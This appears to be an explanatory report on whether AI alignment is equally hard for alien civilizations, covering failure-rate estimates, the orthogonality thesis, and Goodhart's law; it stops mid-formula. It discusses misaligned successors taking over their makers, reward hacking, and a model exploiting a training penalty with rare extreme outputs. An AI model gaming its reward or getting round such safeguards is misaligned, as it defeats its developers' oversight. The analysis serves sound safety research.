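# Whether AI alignment is equally hard for every technological civilization

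## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its builders want. As far as anyone knows, only humans are doing it. But if other technological civilizations exist, many of them may also build AI more capable than themselves. The question is then whether they have the same difficulty aligning it, and how often failing to do so destroys them.

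Published answers differ widely. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of very capable AI, guesses that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He calls this a wild guess, based on a hunch that a fair number of species would be smarter or better coordinated than humans. The astronomer Michael Garrett is much more pessimistic in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He proposes that AI may be a great filter, a barrier that stops nearly all life from spreading through space. In his account, "almost all technical civilisations collapse" once they adopt AI widely, and a typical civilization sends out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years, which would help explain why astronomers have detected no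 signals from other civilizations.

The gap between a third and almost all is partly real disagreement and partly a result of Soares and Garrett counting different disasters. Soares has in mind a species that loses its future to its own AI. Garrett includes that case and also a war in which AI-run weapons set off a nuclear exchange that ends "both artificial and biological technical civilisations".

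### What counts as failure

Developers today train an AI rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They choose a way to score it, run it on a huge number of examples, and keep adjusting the numbers inside it to raise the score. A language model, for instance, is scored first on how well it predicts the next piece of a text, and later on whether human raters or automatic checks approve its answers. The resulting system scores well in the situations it met during training, but that doesn't establish what it will pursue in other situations, with more power.

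*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the alignment field, defines an aligned AI as one that behaves according to the values of "a particular entity", which might be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. For a comparison across civilizations, that entity has to be the AI's makers. In this report, an aligned AI is one that pursues what its own makers, whatever their species, would want on reflection, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had time to think it over. The definition includes reflection because makers can ask for foolish things. A misaligned successor is an AI that permanently takes over from its makers and pursues goals they would not endorse.

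Judging alignment by human values would measure how far aliens share human tastes. That is worth knowing, but it is a different question from whether their AIs are aligned with them. Suppose a species wants, above all else, to cover planets with one kind of moss, and its AI does this faithfully for a billion years. Human visitors might think it a dreadful waste, and by human values it would count as a failure of alignment, even though the AI did what its makers wanted. An AI that killed its makers and then built something humans happen to enjoy would count as a success.

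In a good test case from the discussion of Soares's guess, an alien cares only about how much computronium (matter organized for computing) the universe contains. It builds an AI that turns out to care about the digits of pi, and the AI converts everything it can reach into computers to calculate more of them. The alien therefore gets as much computronium as the universe can supply, although it never wanted digits of pi.

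In a count of failures, this AI has to be recorded as aligned by accident, because it brings about the future its maker would choose on reflection. Its motive is still wrong, or at least different from the alien's. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, uses "alignment" more narrowly, only for interventions that direct an AI towards favourable actions it would not take by default. On his usage, the alien has done no alignment at all. The two usages don't really conflict, because Conitzer is naming an activity, while counting failures requires a word for the result.

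The alien's body is matter like any other, so the AI presumably turns it into computers too, and by its own values the alien should have no objection. The death of the makers is therefore not quite the same thing as alignment failure, although the two coincide for most species, which presumably want to go on living. If this alien also wanted to be alive next year, the same machine would be a misaligned successor.

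Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, uses a somewhat different definition of failure in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He counts it as failure when AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, nobody manages to correct this, and the rogue AIs become the dominant actors, with humans sidelined or dead. Handing power to AIs voluntarily does not count. The two definitions mostly cover the same disasters, but they differ when a civilization willingly gives power it can never take back to an AI whose goals it would have rejected after more thought. If the AI doesn't go rogue, Carlsmith sees no loss of control, although the AI is still a misaligned successor when judged by its makers' reflective wishes.

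Neither definition catches an AI that faithfully serves a tyrant. That could be a horror for everyone else on the planet, but the machine is doing what the people who built it want. (The phrase "the makers" does get blurry when a species disagrees with itself, and no definition entirely removes the blur.)

The failure rate is the share of AI-building civilizations, in a stated class, that end with a misaligned successor. The rate depends on the class. Suppose that forty of a hundred technological civilizations never build such an AI, because they hold back or ruin themselves first. If twenty of the other sixty end with a misaligned successor, the failure rate is a third among AI-builders but a fifth among all technological civilizations. Soares's guess is about technologically advanced species in general. Garrett assumes that AI, and later superintelligent AI, emerges as a natural development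 in every technical civilization, so for Garrett the two classes are the same.

### Three meanings of "universal"

People who say that alignment is a universal problem may mean that every builder faces it, that it is equally severe for every builder, or that every builder fails to solve it. People often treat arguments for the first claim as support for the third.

Every household in a town in the far north faces the obstacle of getting through the winter, but it is less severe for some, since a stone house in the lee of a hill loses less heat than a hut on the ridge. Most households don't freeze, because they know winter is coming and stack wood. Even if the houses were identical and equally exposed to the cold, who froze would depend on who had stacked enough. To conclude that the whole town freezes, one has to add a claim about the townspeople, that nobody has enough wood, which can't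 be inferred from the weather.

Garrett adds a claim of this kind. He writes that the rise of AI that improves itself is something "all biologically-based technical civilisations will encounter", so they all face the obstacle. He also expects AI to advance faster than space travel everywhere, as it has on Earth, which suggests that the obstacle is roughly as severe for each of them. His conclusion rests on a further claim, that probably all technical civilizations will badly misjudge what AI is going to do to them. He argues that the pace of change has no parallel in the history of science, but he has only human science to go on, so this is weak support for a claim about every civilization's foresight. Garrett also urges strict regulation on Earth, which would have little point if forewarned civilizations could do no better than the rest.

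*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter (2026)* treats the danger as real. Its main claim is that if a civilization gets past the threshold of AI and autonomous industry, it becomes hard to explain why it would not send at least quiet probes outward. This claim leaves open how many civilizations get past the threshold.

*Paths and waystations in AI safety*, by Carlsmith, splits the alignment problem in two for Earth. The "problem profile" is the set of technical facts that determine how hard alignment is, such as which training methods produce AIs that scheme against their developers, or which errors in a training signal lead to which bad goals. A civilization can't choose these facts. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which a civilization would avoid failure. It depends mainly on how much the civilization learns about building AI safely, how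 well it can judge the risk of a given system, and whether it can hold back when the risk is too high. Its overall chance of avoiding failure is the average of its chances of coping with each possible problem profile, weighted by how likely that profile is to be the true one.

Carlsmith has one civilization in mind. Once there are many, the technical facts divide further, because some of them depend on what the builders want or on the sort of AI they build. A species that never trains its machines in the human way has no reason to care which of the human training methods breed schemers. The computronium alien has an easy time because machines with all sorts of goals would find a use for more computers. The shared difficulty is what remains: the part of the alignment problem that is the same for every civilization that attempts it. Competence is the skill, caution, coordination and time that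 a given civilization brings to it. Setting local differences aside, a civilization fails when

shared difficulty > its competence

and the failure rate is the share of civilizations for which this holds.

Even if every civilization faces the same difficulty, the share that fails depends on how high that difficulty is and how competence is spread among them. To use invented numbers, suppose competence is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a civilization fails when its competence is below the difficulty. If the difficulty is 33 for all of them, about a third fail, which is Soares's figure. If it is 95, nearly all fail, which is Garrett's figure, though not quite the kind of failure he describes.

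The same comparison helps reconcile Soares's guess of one in three for aliens with MIRI's *The Problem*, which gives human extinction as the default outcome unless governments step in to halt development. The two are consistent if humans are towards the low end of the range of competence, which is roughly what Soares believes.

A single scale is crude. Carlsmith notes that problems and competence both have many dimensions, and uses a line from easy to hard only for simplicity. A civilization that is very good at theory but very bad at restraint might survive one version of the problem and die of another that looked no harder. Nobody has units for measuring difficulty or competence either. The inequality is useful mainly for separating claims about the problem from claims about the builders.

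### Why the answer matters

The failure rate matters to a debate about cooperation between civilizations that can never meet. In acausal trade, two agents cannot communicate or affect each other, but each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. Neither needs direct evidence that the other exists, but the reference article *Acausal trade* explains that each must infer some probability that a suitable partner exists.

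Whether such cooperation is worthwhile can depend on how many partners there are and what they value. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred, 2024) gives an example with a million agents. Each agent either takes $1 for its own values or produces $3 to be split evenly among all the agents' values. An agent whose choice is slightly correlated with the others' choices can expect about $30 for its own values if it shares, and about $21 if it doesn't. Nearly all of the $30 comes from the 990,000 agents whose values differ from its own. Misaligned AIs can also be partners, so a high rate of alignment failure need not eliminate the opportunity to cooperate, but fewer of the partners would hold the values of any species that evolved.

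The number of civilizations that solve alignment could matter even more to those that fail. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, defends the idea that acausal trade, or simulations run by civilizations that succeeded, could lead a misaligned AI to leave its makers alive. Soares had argued against such hopes. If nearly every civilization fails, few will be left to offer such trades or run such simulations. It is also disputed whether anyone should act on this kind of reasoning. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that it gives guidance to humans or early AIs, and probably even to advanced superintelligences.

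The failure rate also affects how much value is lost if another civilization takes humanity's place. Maxime Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) offers two hypotheses to investigate. The first is that other space-faring civilizations will claim most of the resources within humanity's reach whether or not humanity expands, and the second is that they would do about as much good with each unit of those resources as humanity would. If both are true, preventing human extinction matters less than people concerned with the very long run usually suppose, and making sure that whatever humanity sends into space is aligned matters more. Philosophers disagree about the first hypothesis. In an exchange that Riché quotes, William MacAskill thinks one could reasonably put 90% on aliens settling the star systems that humans would have settled, while Toby Ord thinks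 it more likely that humanity is alone in the part of the universe it can affect.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a civilization with an aligned AI does as much good with its stars as humanity would, and that a misaligned successor does none. If humanity's replacement is drawn at random from the civilizations that build AI, the expected share of humanity's good that it achieves is one minus the failure rate. That share is two-thirds if a third of them fail, and close to zero if almost all do. If a civilization and its AI die together, no replacement comes, and the stars humanity would have used go unused.

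## Whether any level of intelligence can serve any goal

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine could, for example, have producing moss as its only final goal. The thesis is the main reason for thinking that builders can't rely on intelligence to bring the right goals with it. If intelligence always did so, a civilization could build the most capable machine it knew how to build without taking any care over its goals, and the failure rate would be zero.

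### What the thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He doesn't include wisdom or other qualities that people sometimes associate with the word.

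He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) admits that the thesis, taken literally, is false. His counterexample is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. (A Gödel statement is, roughly, a true statement that a given reasoner cannot prove, so the statement this agent must prove changes each time it becomes more intelligent.) He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining final goals.

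Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, an agent that pursues a given goal is possible. In the strong form, that agent need not be any more complicated or less efficient than other agents, and the only difficulty it faces is that of the goal itself. Suppose a very rich alien offered humans a million dollars for every paperclip they made. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and they would still remember to eat. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same practical questions, so if the strong form is true, it can answer them at least as well. Some goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, are impossible whether an agent is paid to pursue them or wants them for their own sake.

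Neither form includes the claim that training tends to give machines goals their builders don't want. A pack of cards can be laid out in any order with equal ease, but we can't infer from that how a particular dealer shuffles. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* attributes some of the confusion to the name. People who know "orthogonal" from statistics tend to take it to mean "not correlated", which would suggest that alignment is extremely unlikely, but the usual arguments establish only that bad combinations are possible. Anton Geraschenko (2016) had already complained that people defend a true but useless version of the thesis and then apply a useful but implausible one. The complaint is fair against anyone who defends the weak form and then draws conclusions about what training will produce.

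### The case for the thesis

One argument against the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent will form certain beliefs about what is good, and that those beliefs will motivate it. The second step fails if David Hume was right that a belief, even one about what would be good to do, cannot move anyone to act without some desire.

Bostrom draws on Hume's view of motivation but doesn't think his argument depends on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them. It could also be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs, or have a design so foreign that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires. Yudkowsky's argument relies on an even weaker assumption. A paperclip maximizer, the stock example of a powerful AI with a trivial goal, has to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce,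 and which plan would produce a great many. Both are questions of fact, which the machine can answer without deciding whether paperclips are worth having.

A simple model of an agent, made from a planner and a goal, shows how the two could come apart. Let P(w | a) be the probability that outcome w follows if the agent takes action a, and let U(w) be a number for how well w satisfies the agent's goal. The agent takes whichever action a makes

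Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

largest, where the sum runs over all the outcomes w. The agent's skill lies in how good its probabilities are and how well it searches through possible actions. Its goal lies in U. An engineer who swapped one U for another would change what the agent wants and leave the skill alone.

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward signal its designer chooses, but no computer could run it. To get from AIXI to real machines, Armstrong imagines a similarly impossible agent with an arbitrary goal, whose task is to design an AI that could run in the real world and would serve that goal. This argument is a little hasty, because it assumes that a highly capable machine of this kind is possible, which is exactly what an opponent would dispute.

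His argument from oracles is better. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. A human-level AI that wants moss, once connected to an oracle, could ask what each of its options would lead to and take the one that yields the most moss. Together they would make a superintelligent moss-grower. Someone who denies the thesis has to say that nobody could build an oracle, or that it would stop working when connected to an AI with certain goals. But any superintelligence has to foresee the results of its own actions, and it is hard to see why that foresight would work for some goals and not others.

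The planner-plus-goal model itself is open to doubt. *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, a preprint, points out that AIXI can do arbitrarily well or badly depending on the choice of universal Turing machine, in effect the basic computer through which it interprets everything. The preprint concludes that intelligence can't be separated from the body it runs on. Yudkowsky grants that a computable relative of AIXI can only have goals about its own sense data, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to give it a goal about diamonds out in the world. So the model is less general than the formula suggests. But the weak form fails only if there is a goal that no machine of any design could pursue well, and neither point identifies one.

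Armstrong argues that if a goal ruled out intelligence, several other things would have to be true. A human society that badly wanted to build a capable machine with that goal would have to fail, even with a million years and huge resources. No method of training and no course of evolution could produce a capable agent with the goal. Neither human societies nor "any hypothetical alien societies" could effectively pursue it themselves. Armstrong thinks the claim about human societies contradicts everything known about human nature, which seems too confident, since it is hard to name a society that has pursued one arbitrary goal for long. But a single case would be enough to show that a particular goal is compatible with intelligence, such as a species that really does want moss above everything else and is good at getting it.

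The orthogonality thesis could be false without anyone being safer. Armstrong distinguishes two ways it could fail. Under incompleteness, there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. Under convergence, all such superintelligences end up with one of a few goals. Convergence would have to happen even if the builders knew about it and tried to prevent it, which he considers very unlikely. He finds incompleteness more plausible, but builders could stop worrying only if superintelligences converged on goals that the builders would be happy with.

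### Whether understanding changes what a mind wants

The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may have a common root. If they do, moral responsiveness could be a deep feature of any very capable system, and hard to remove without damaging the rest of the system. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, observes that this is compatible with the thesis that any level of intelligence can serve any goal, because Railton is talking about what happens by default, not what is possible. If Railton's suggestion were true, it would still undermine much of the worry about AI.

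People who expect intelligence and morality to go together also appeal to history. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's example that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Armstrong's counterexamples include the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, the physicist Philipp Lenard and Ted Kaczynski. All of these people had human brains and childhoods, so they are weak evidence about machines, and even weaker evidence about machines that another species might build.

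Dung's main reply is that understanding morality is different from being motivated by it. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers ever written without caring about doing what they recommend.

Müller and Cannon (2022) argue that an AI needs general intelligence to escape human control, while the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to given ends. A generally intelligent machine could question whether paperclips were a sensible thing to want. Dung agrees that it could, but if it currently wants only paperclips, it has no motive to change its goal, because doing so would mean fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky compares this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't currently want anyone killed.

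Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge this reply in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, arguing that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. When an agent drops a goal, it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. If they are right, a perfectly rational paperclip maximizer might stop wanting paperclips. That would weaken Dung's reply, but it gives no reason to expect the maximizer to move towards morality. It would also be a mixed blessing for builders, since a machine that started out wanting what they want could stop wanting that too.

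*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and rejects the separation of intelligence from values. It argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This seems right about animals. Bostrom himself expects an evolved alien to have motives related to things like food, injury, predators and offspring, and a social alien might well resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake, so its goals could be much less human-like than an alien's. The same is true of AI that aliens build, so an alien species might have more in common with humans than with its own AI.

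Other critics accept that a paperclip maximizer is possible but doubt that it would last. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum essay from April 2026, argues that such a narrow goal is hard to maintain. "Paperclip" is a human-scale concept, so the machine would have to keep redefining it as its understanding of physics changes. Rivals that value capability for its own sake have no such burden and may outcompete it. *Orthogonality is expensive* argues similarly that designing a system with goals completely separate from its general-purpose planning is possible but very inefficient.

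Some goals, unlike making paperclips, depend on a false theory. Geraschenko's test cases for the thesis include maximizing phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. This goal is clear enough until the agent learns some chemistry and finds that phlogiston doesn't exist. The agent can then keep wanting it anyway or decide that it had really wanted something else, perhaps heat or oxygen, and the original goal doesn't settle which. In this case, greater understanding puts pressure on the agent to revise its goal, but not toward any particular replacement.

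These considerations count against the strong form, and may well refute it for machines that have to compete with one another. But they give the machines' makers little reassurance, because the essay predicts that the pursuit of intelligence for its own sake will win, and it states that "no love for humans follows". A goal like "look after the people who built you" would also have to survive every change in the machine's picture of the world, and it is much more complicated than a goal about bent wire. Yudkowsky reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some goals can stay stable in powerful AIs, and that goals friendly to humans may not be among them. In that case the orthogonality thesis would be false and alignment would be harder.

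### Moral truths that motivate

Moral realists can offer AI builders a more reassuring argument, which Dung sets out, following the mathematician Olle Häggström. It has three premises: some moral claims are objectively true, a superintelligence could find out which, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Philosophers call the third premise strong moral internalism. Together, the premises seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

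Many philosophers take these premises seriously. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards some form of internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely to reject internalism, so the real share is presumably lower. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that an AI far better than humans at grasping mathematical facts would probably grasp moral facts as well. It adds that being able to imagine a paperclip maximizer is little evidence that one is possible, which is fair, since people can imagine many impossible things.

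Bostrom replies that a machine could be flawless at finding means to ends and still lack whatever faculty it takes to comprehend moral facts fully. Dung's reply depends on what internalism means. Strong internalists don't usually deny that a professor of moral philosophy could give excellent ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow any of it, but they say she isn't sincerely making moral judgements when she uses the word "ought". They would have to say the same of a machine that declared killing wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, and the machine would be no less dangerous for being described that way.

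To refute the thesis, a moral realist would need to establish the empirical claim that no mind can get very good at predicting and planning without also being moved by moral truths. Nobody has shown this to be false of every possible mind, but there isn't much evidence for it either. Even philosophers sympathetic to moral realism tend not to go that far. In *Against Coercion*, Maria Sekatskaya (2026) thinks there is "a decent chance" that humans and AIs would agree about values if moral truths are objective, but she insists that recognizing an obligation doesn't force anyone to act on it.

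### What the thesis implies for other species

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, so whether it is true does not depend on who builds them. If it is true, then for any species whose wishes are feasible and consistent, there is some possible AI that wants what that species wants. The thesis would also mean that if a species builds an AI with the wrong goals, the AI's intelligence alone will not correct the mistake.

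Suppose instead that moral truths exist and do motivate any sufficiently intelligent mind. Sekatskaya compares this to mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who each prove a theorem correctly all reach the same result. AIs built by civilizations with no contact would then pursue much the same goals, whatever their makers had asked for. A moral AI would have a duty to disobey instructions that conflicted with morality. A species that already cared about the right things would get a well-behaved AI with little effort. The moss species might get one that stopped the planting because it found better uses for the planets, and that AI could be a misaligned successor even though it was morally right.

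Whether the machine is a misaligned successor depends on how reflection would change its makers. If moral truths motivate every mind that understands them, they should motivate the makers too. The moss species would then come to agree with the machine, the machine would count as aligned, and the failure rate would be zero. The machine is misaligned only if something in its makers resists those truths, such as a craving for moss strong enough to override what they know to be right.

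Dung suggests that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AIs but not in humans. If other evolved species are like humans in this respect, thoughtful members of many species might come to want much the same future, but each species would still have to get its AIs to pursue it.

Evolution might produce some moral agreement even if there are no objective moral truths. Sekatskaya expects nearly any social species to have a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out. This would limit how much the species that build AI differ in their values. It would limit their AIs less because, as she acknowledges, an AI that can rewrite itself could delete an inherited moral sense. She thinks an AI that truly identified with its values would refuse to delete them, much as a parent would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about babies, but the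 AI has to have the values in the first place. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, warns that theories philosophers have framed around human ethics may need substantial revision before they apply to AIs. They may need it for aliens as well, which is a reason to be cautious about all these predictions.

The thesis does not show how often alignment would fail. Bostrom says in a footnote that even if a goal can be combined with superintelligence, doing so isn't necessarily easy in practice, and Armstrong thinks the thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning. Counting goals doesn't give a failure rate either, because builders don't pick goals at random. A random goal would almost certainly be disastrous for a given species, since the goals that would horrify it vastly outnumber the ones it would welcome. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes more modestly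 that developers shouldn't be extremely confident, before deployment, that their AI lacks dangerous goals.

How often training goes wrong is a separate question, and people dispute it on different evidence. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) presents test results from AI models as a sign that general capability naturally brings common sense, which would make the paperclip scenario unlikely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that known cases of AIs learning the wrong goal fall far short of what a catastrophe would require, and that any current language model can explain why such goals are mistaken. The second point is weak because a model can explain a mistake without caring about it. The known cases are the right kind of evidence, but they come only from systems that one species has built so far. On the invented scale from 0 to 100, the orthogonality thesis means we can't assume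 that the shared difficulty is zero. It is equally consistent with a difficulty of 2, which nearly every civilization would overcome, and with one of 95.

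## What happens when a measure of success is optimized hard

If intelligence doesn't supply the right goals, builders have to supply them. Developers on Earth do this mostly by training AI to raise a score, which is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. The moss species would also need a proxy, because it can't put "a planet covered with moss" directly into a training run. It could use the amount of green light a planet reflects.

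Raising a proxy for success usually helps at first, but under enough optimization pressure it may stop helping or start to do harm. The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this in 1975, when writing about monetary policy. Goodhart's law is now usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Most of the familiar examples involve schools, companies and other human institutions. Whether other civilizations should expect the same trouble depends on how much of it comes from people and how much from optimization itself.

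### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four kinds (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), none of which requires a human being.

A regressional effect comes from noise. If the moss species surveys a million planets and picks the one with the highest green reading, that planet is probably mossy, but measurement error probably also inflated its reading. An extremal effect comes from going beyond the range in which anyone has checked the proxy. Among ordinary planets, more green may well mean more moss, while the greenest planet is green because of copper salts. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit.

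A causal effect arises when the builder's own actions change the relationship between the measure and the goal. If someone puts windmills wherever the wind is strongest, enough of them will slow the wind down. An adversarial effect requires a second party with different goals, but that party doesn't have to be intelligent. Birds avoid brightly coloured butterflies that taste foul, and some harmless butterflies have evolved the same colours. Similarly, an AI that gets credit for green readings could paint rocks green.

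The regressional effect is the mildest of the four, but Manheim and Garrabrant write that it "cannot be avoided" with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests handling it with Bayes' rule, which in practice means lowering a high score by the amount luck is expected to have added. The builder is then not surprised by the result, but still misses what a better measure would have found. The extremal effect is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

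### When more optimization helps

Suppose that

proxy = true value + error

and that the true value and the error are independent, each following a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). A builder examines a million options and takes the one with the highest proxy. The proxy has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the best of a million draws from a bell curve lies on average about 4.86 standard deviations above the middle. The winner therefore scores about 6.9. Since the true value and the error contribute equally to the spread of the proxy, each supplies on average half of the winning score, so the winner's true value is about 3.4.

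The builder gets an option worth half its proxy score. That is still far better than a random option, which is worth 0 on average, but with a perfect measure the builder would have found one worth about 4.9. Searching harder still improves the result, and with a billion options the true value of the chosen one rises to about 4.3.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome benign. Among the very highest-scoring options, the correlation between proxy and true value shrinks towards zero, yet the expected true value keeps going up. They also let the error depend on the true value. If a is the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them, then at high scores

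expected true value ≈ (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × proxy

In the example above, a and b are 1 and c is 0, which gives one half. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove the result for cases where the true value varies more than the error. If the error varies more and has a strong negative correlation with the true value, a + c can be negative, so raising the proxy does harm from the start. A builder who compared the proxy with actual results on a few ordinary options would probably notice this.

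Heavy-tailed error is more dangerous. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value falls off more slowly than any exponential, as it does for financial gains and losses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) assumes that the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, and that the true value's own tail is sufficiently thinner. It proves that as the builder demands higher and higher scores, the expected true value returns to the average over all options, so selection eventually does no better on average than choosing at random.

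This happens because a very high score requires a rare event. When both tails are thin, as with two bell curves, a high score most likely comes from a high true value and a high error together. When the error's tail is heavy, a single enormous error is by far the most likely explanation, and the score then carries almost no information about the true value.

For a numerical comparison, suppose the true value is as before, but the chance that the error exceeds x is now 1/x³ for any x above 1.

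| How the builder chooses | Expected true value with bell-curve error | Expected true value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the top 10% on the proxy | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| The best of a million | 3.4 | 0.04 |

Across all the options, the heavy-tailed proxy correlates better with the true value than the other proxy does, at about 0.76 against 0.71. A careful builder who tested both on ordinary cases would therefore pick the heavy-tailed one. It would work well at first, but optimizing it as hard as possible would lose nearly all of the true value.

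Kwa and colleagues mainly study a safeguard for training language models on human ratings, in which developers penalize the model for straying too far from an earlier version of itself. If the error is heavy-tailed, some possible models defeat the safeguard. Such a model behaves like the earlier version almost all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous error in its favour. These rare outputs can raise the average score without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero, even though the model is no more useful than the earlier version. Kwa and colleagues don't think training would necessarily find these models. They also examined two open reward models (the programs that score outputs during training), and the scores looked mostly thin-tailed.

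Optimizing a proxy hard can fail even when its errors have thin tails, if the error depends on the true value. In an example adapted from the same paper, the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad options, but for options with a true value between −1 and 1 it has a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is unbiased everywhere and has no heavy tail. But nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre options with large positive errors, so when the search is hard enough, the expected true value of the chosen option is at most 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains why earlier experiments found models getting worse under heavy training even though reward models seem to have thin tails.

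Optimization can also leave the builder worse off than choosing at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong law in which large errors in the proxy go with low true values. Pushing up the proxy then drives the true value to its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the error's tail is somewhat thinner, so a builder can't judge the danger by measuring the tail alone.

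These theorems are about sums of random quantities, so they hold for every civilization. Which theorem applies could still depend on the species, because the size of the errors and what they correlate with depend on the builder's instruments and on the habits of whoever judges the machine's work. A species whose judges make many small mistakes is better off than one whose judges are almost always right but very occasionally accept something absurd.

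### What an incomplete objective leaves out

Besides measuring the right thing inaccurately, a proxy may leave something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. The designer wants more of every attribute, but resources are finite, so past some point more of one means less of another. The machine keeps raising its score on the objective for as long as it can.

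"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that the designer's utility eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad by the designer's own standards, which tends to happen when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one attribute the measure leaves out must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage.

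The proof starts with any level of utility and the set of all possible states of the world that are at least that good. One state in this set scores highest on the machine's objective. From there, the machine can raise its score further by taking a little away from an attribute its objective ignores and using the freed resources to increase one that counts. The state it is heading for therefore can't be in the set, so it must fall below the chosen level. The same argument works for every level.

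Imagine a species that has 100 units of land, divided between moss and open water, and values the land at the units of moss multiplied by the units of water. It starts with 20 units of moss and 80 of water, for a value of 1,600. A machine rewarded only for moss converts water to moss, which at first raises the value, to a peak of 2,500 at 50 units of each. But the machine keeps converting, and the value falls to 900 at 90 units of moss and to zero when no water is left.

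Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say in a footnote that "human" in their model refers to any designer. Their theorem assumes nothing about the designer's body, brain or history, but it does assume that the designer wants more than one thing, and not just more and more of any single one. The theorem would not apply to a species that wanted only one, easily measured thing.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related conclusion from five axioms, including that quality has many dimensions and that evaluation and resources are finite. Under these axioms, an optimized agent puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation doesn't cover, regardless of the training method. They expect this shortfall to grow as agents acquire more tools, because the number of ways tools can interact grows much faster than anyone can add checks. None of the axioms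 is about humans either. The result is less alarming than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, because too little effort can have minor effects, as when a machine plants moss well but leaves the edges untidy.

How much would a builder have to specify to be safe? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a very capable AI with a fixed objective that concerns only outcomes. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which is itself no higher than what a machine acting in ignorance would achieve. To stay above the threshold, the objective must contain at least

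D / p

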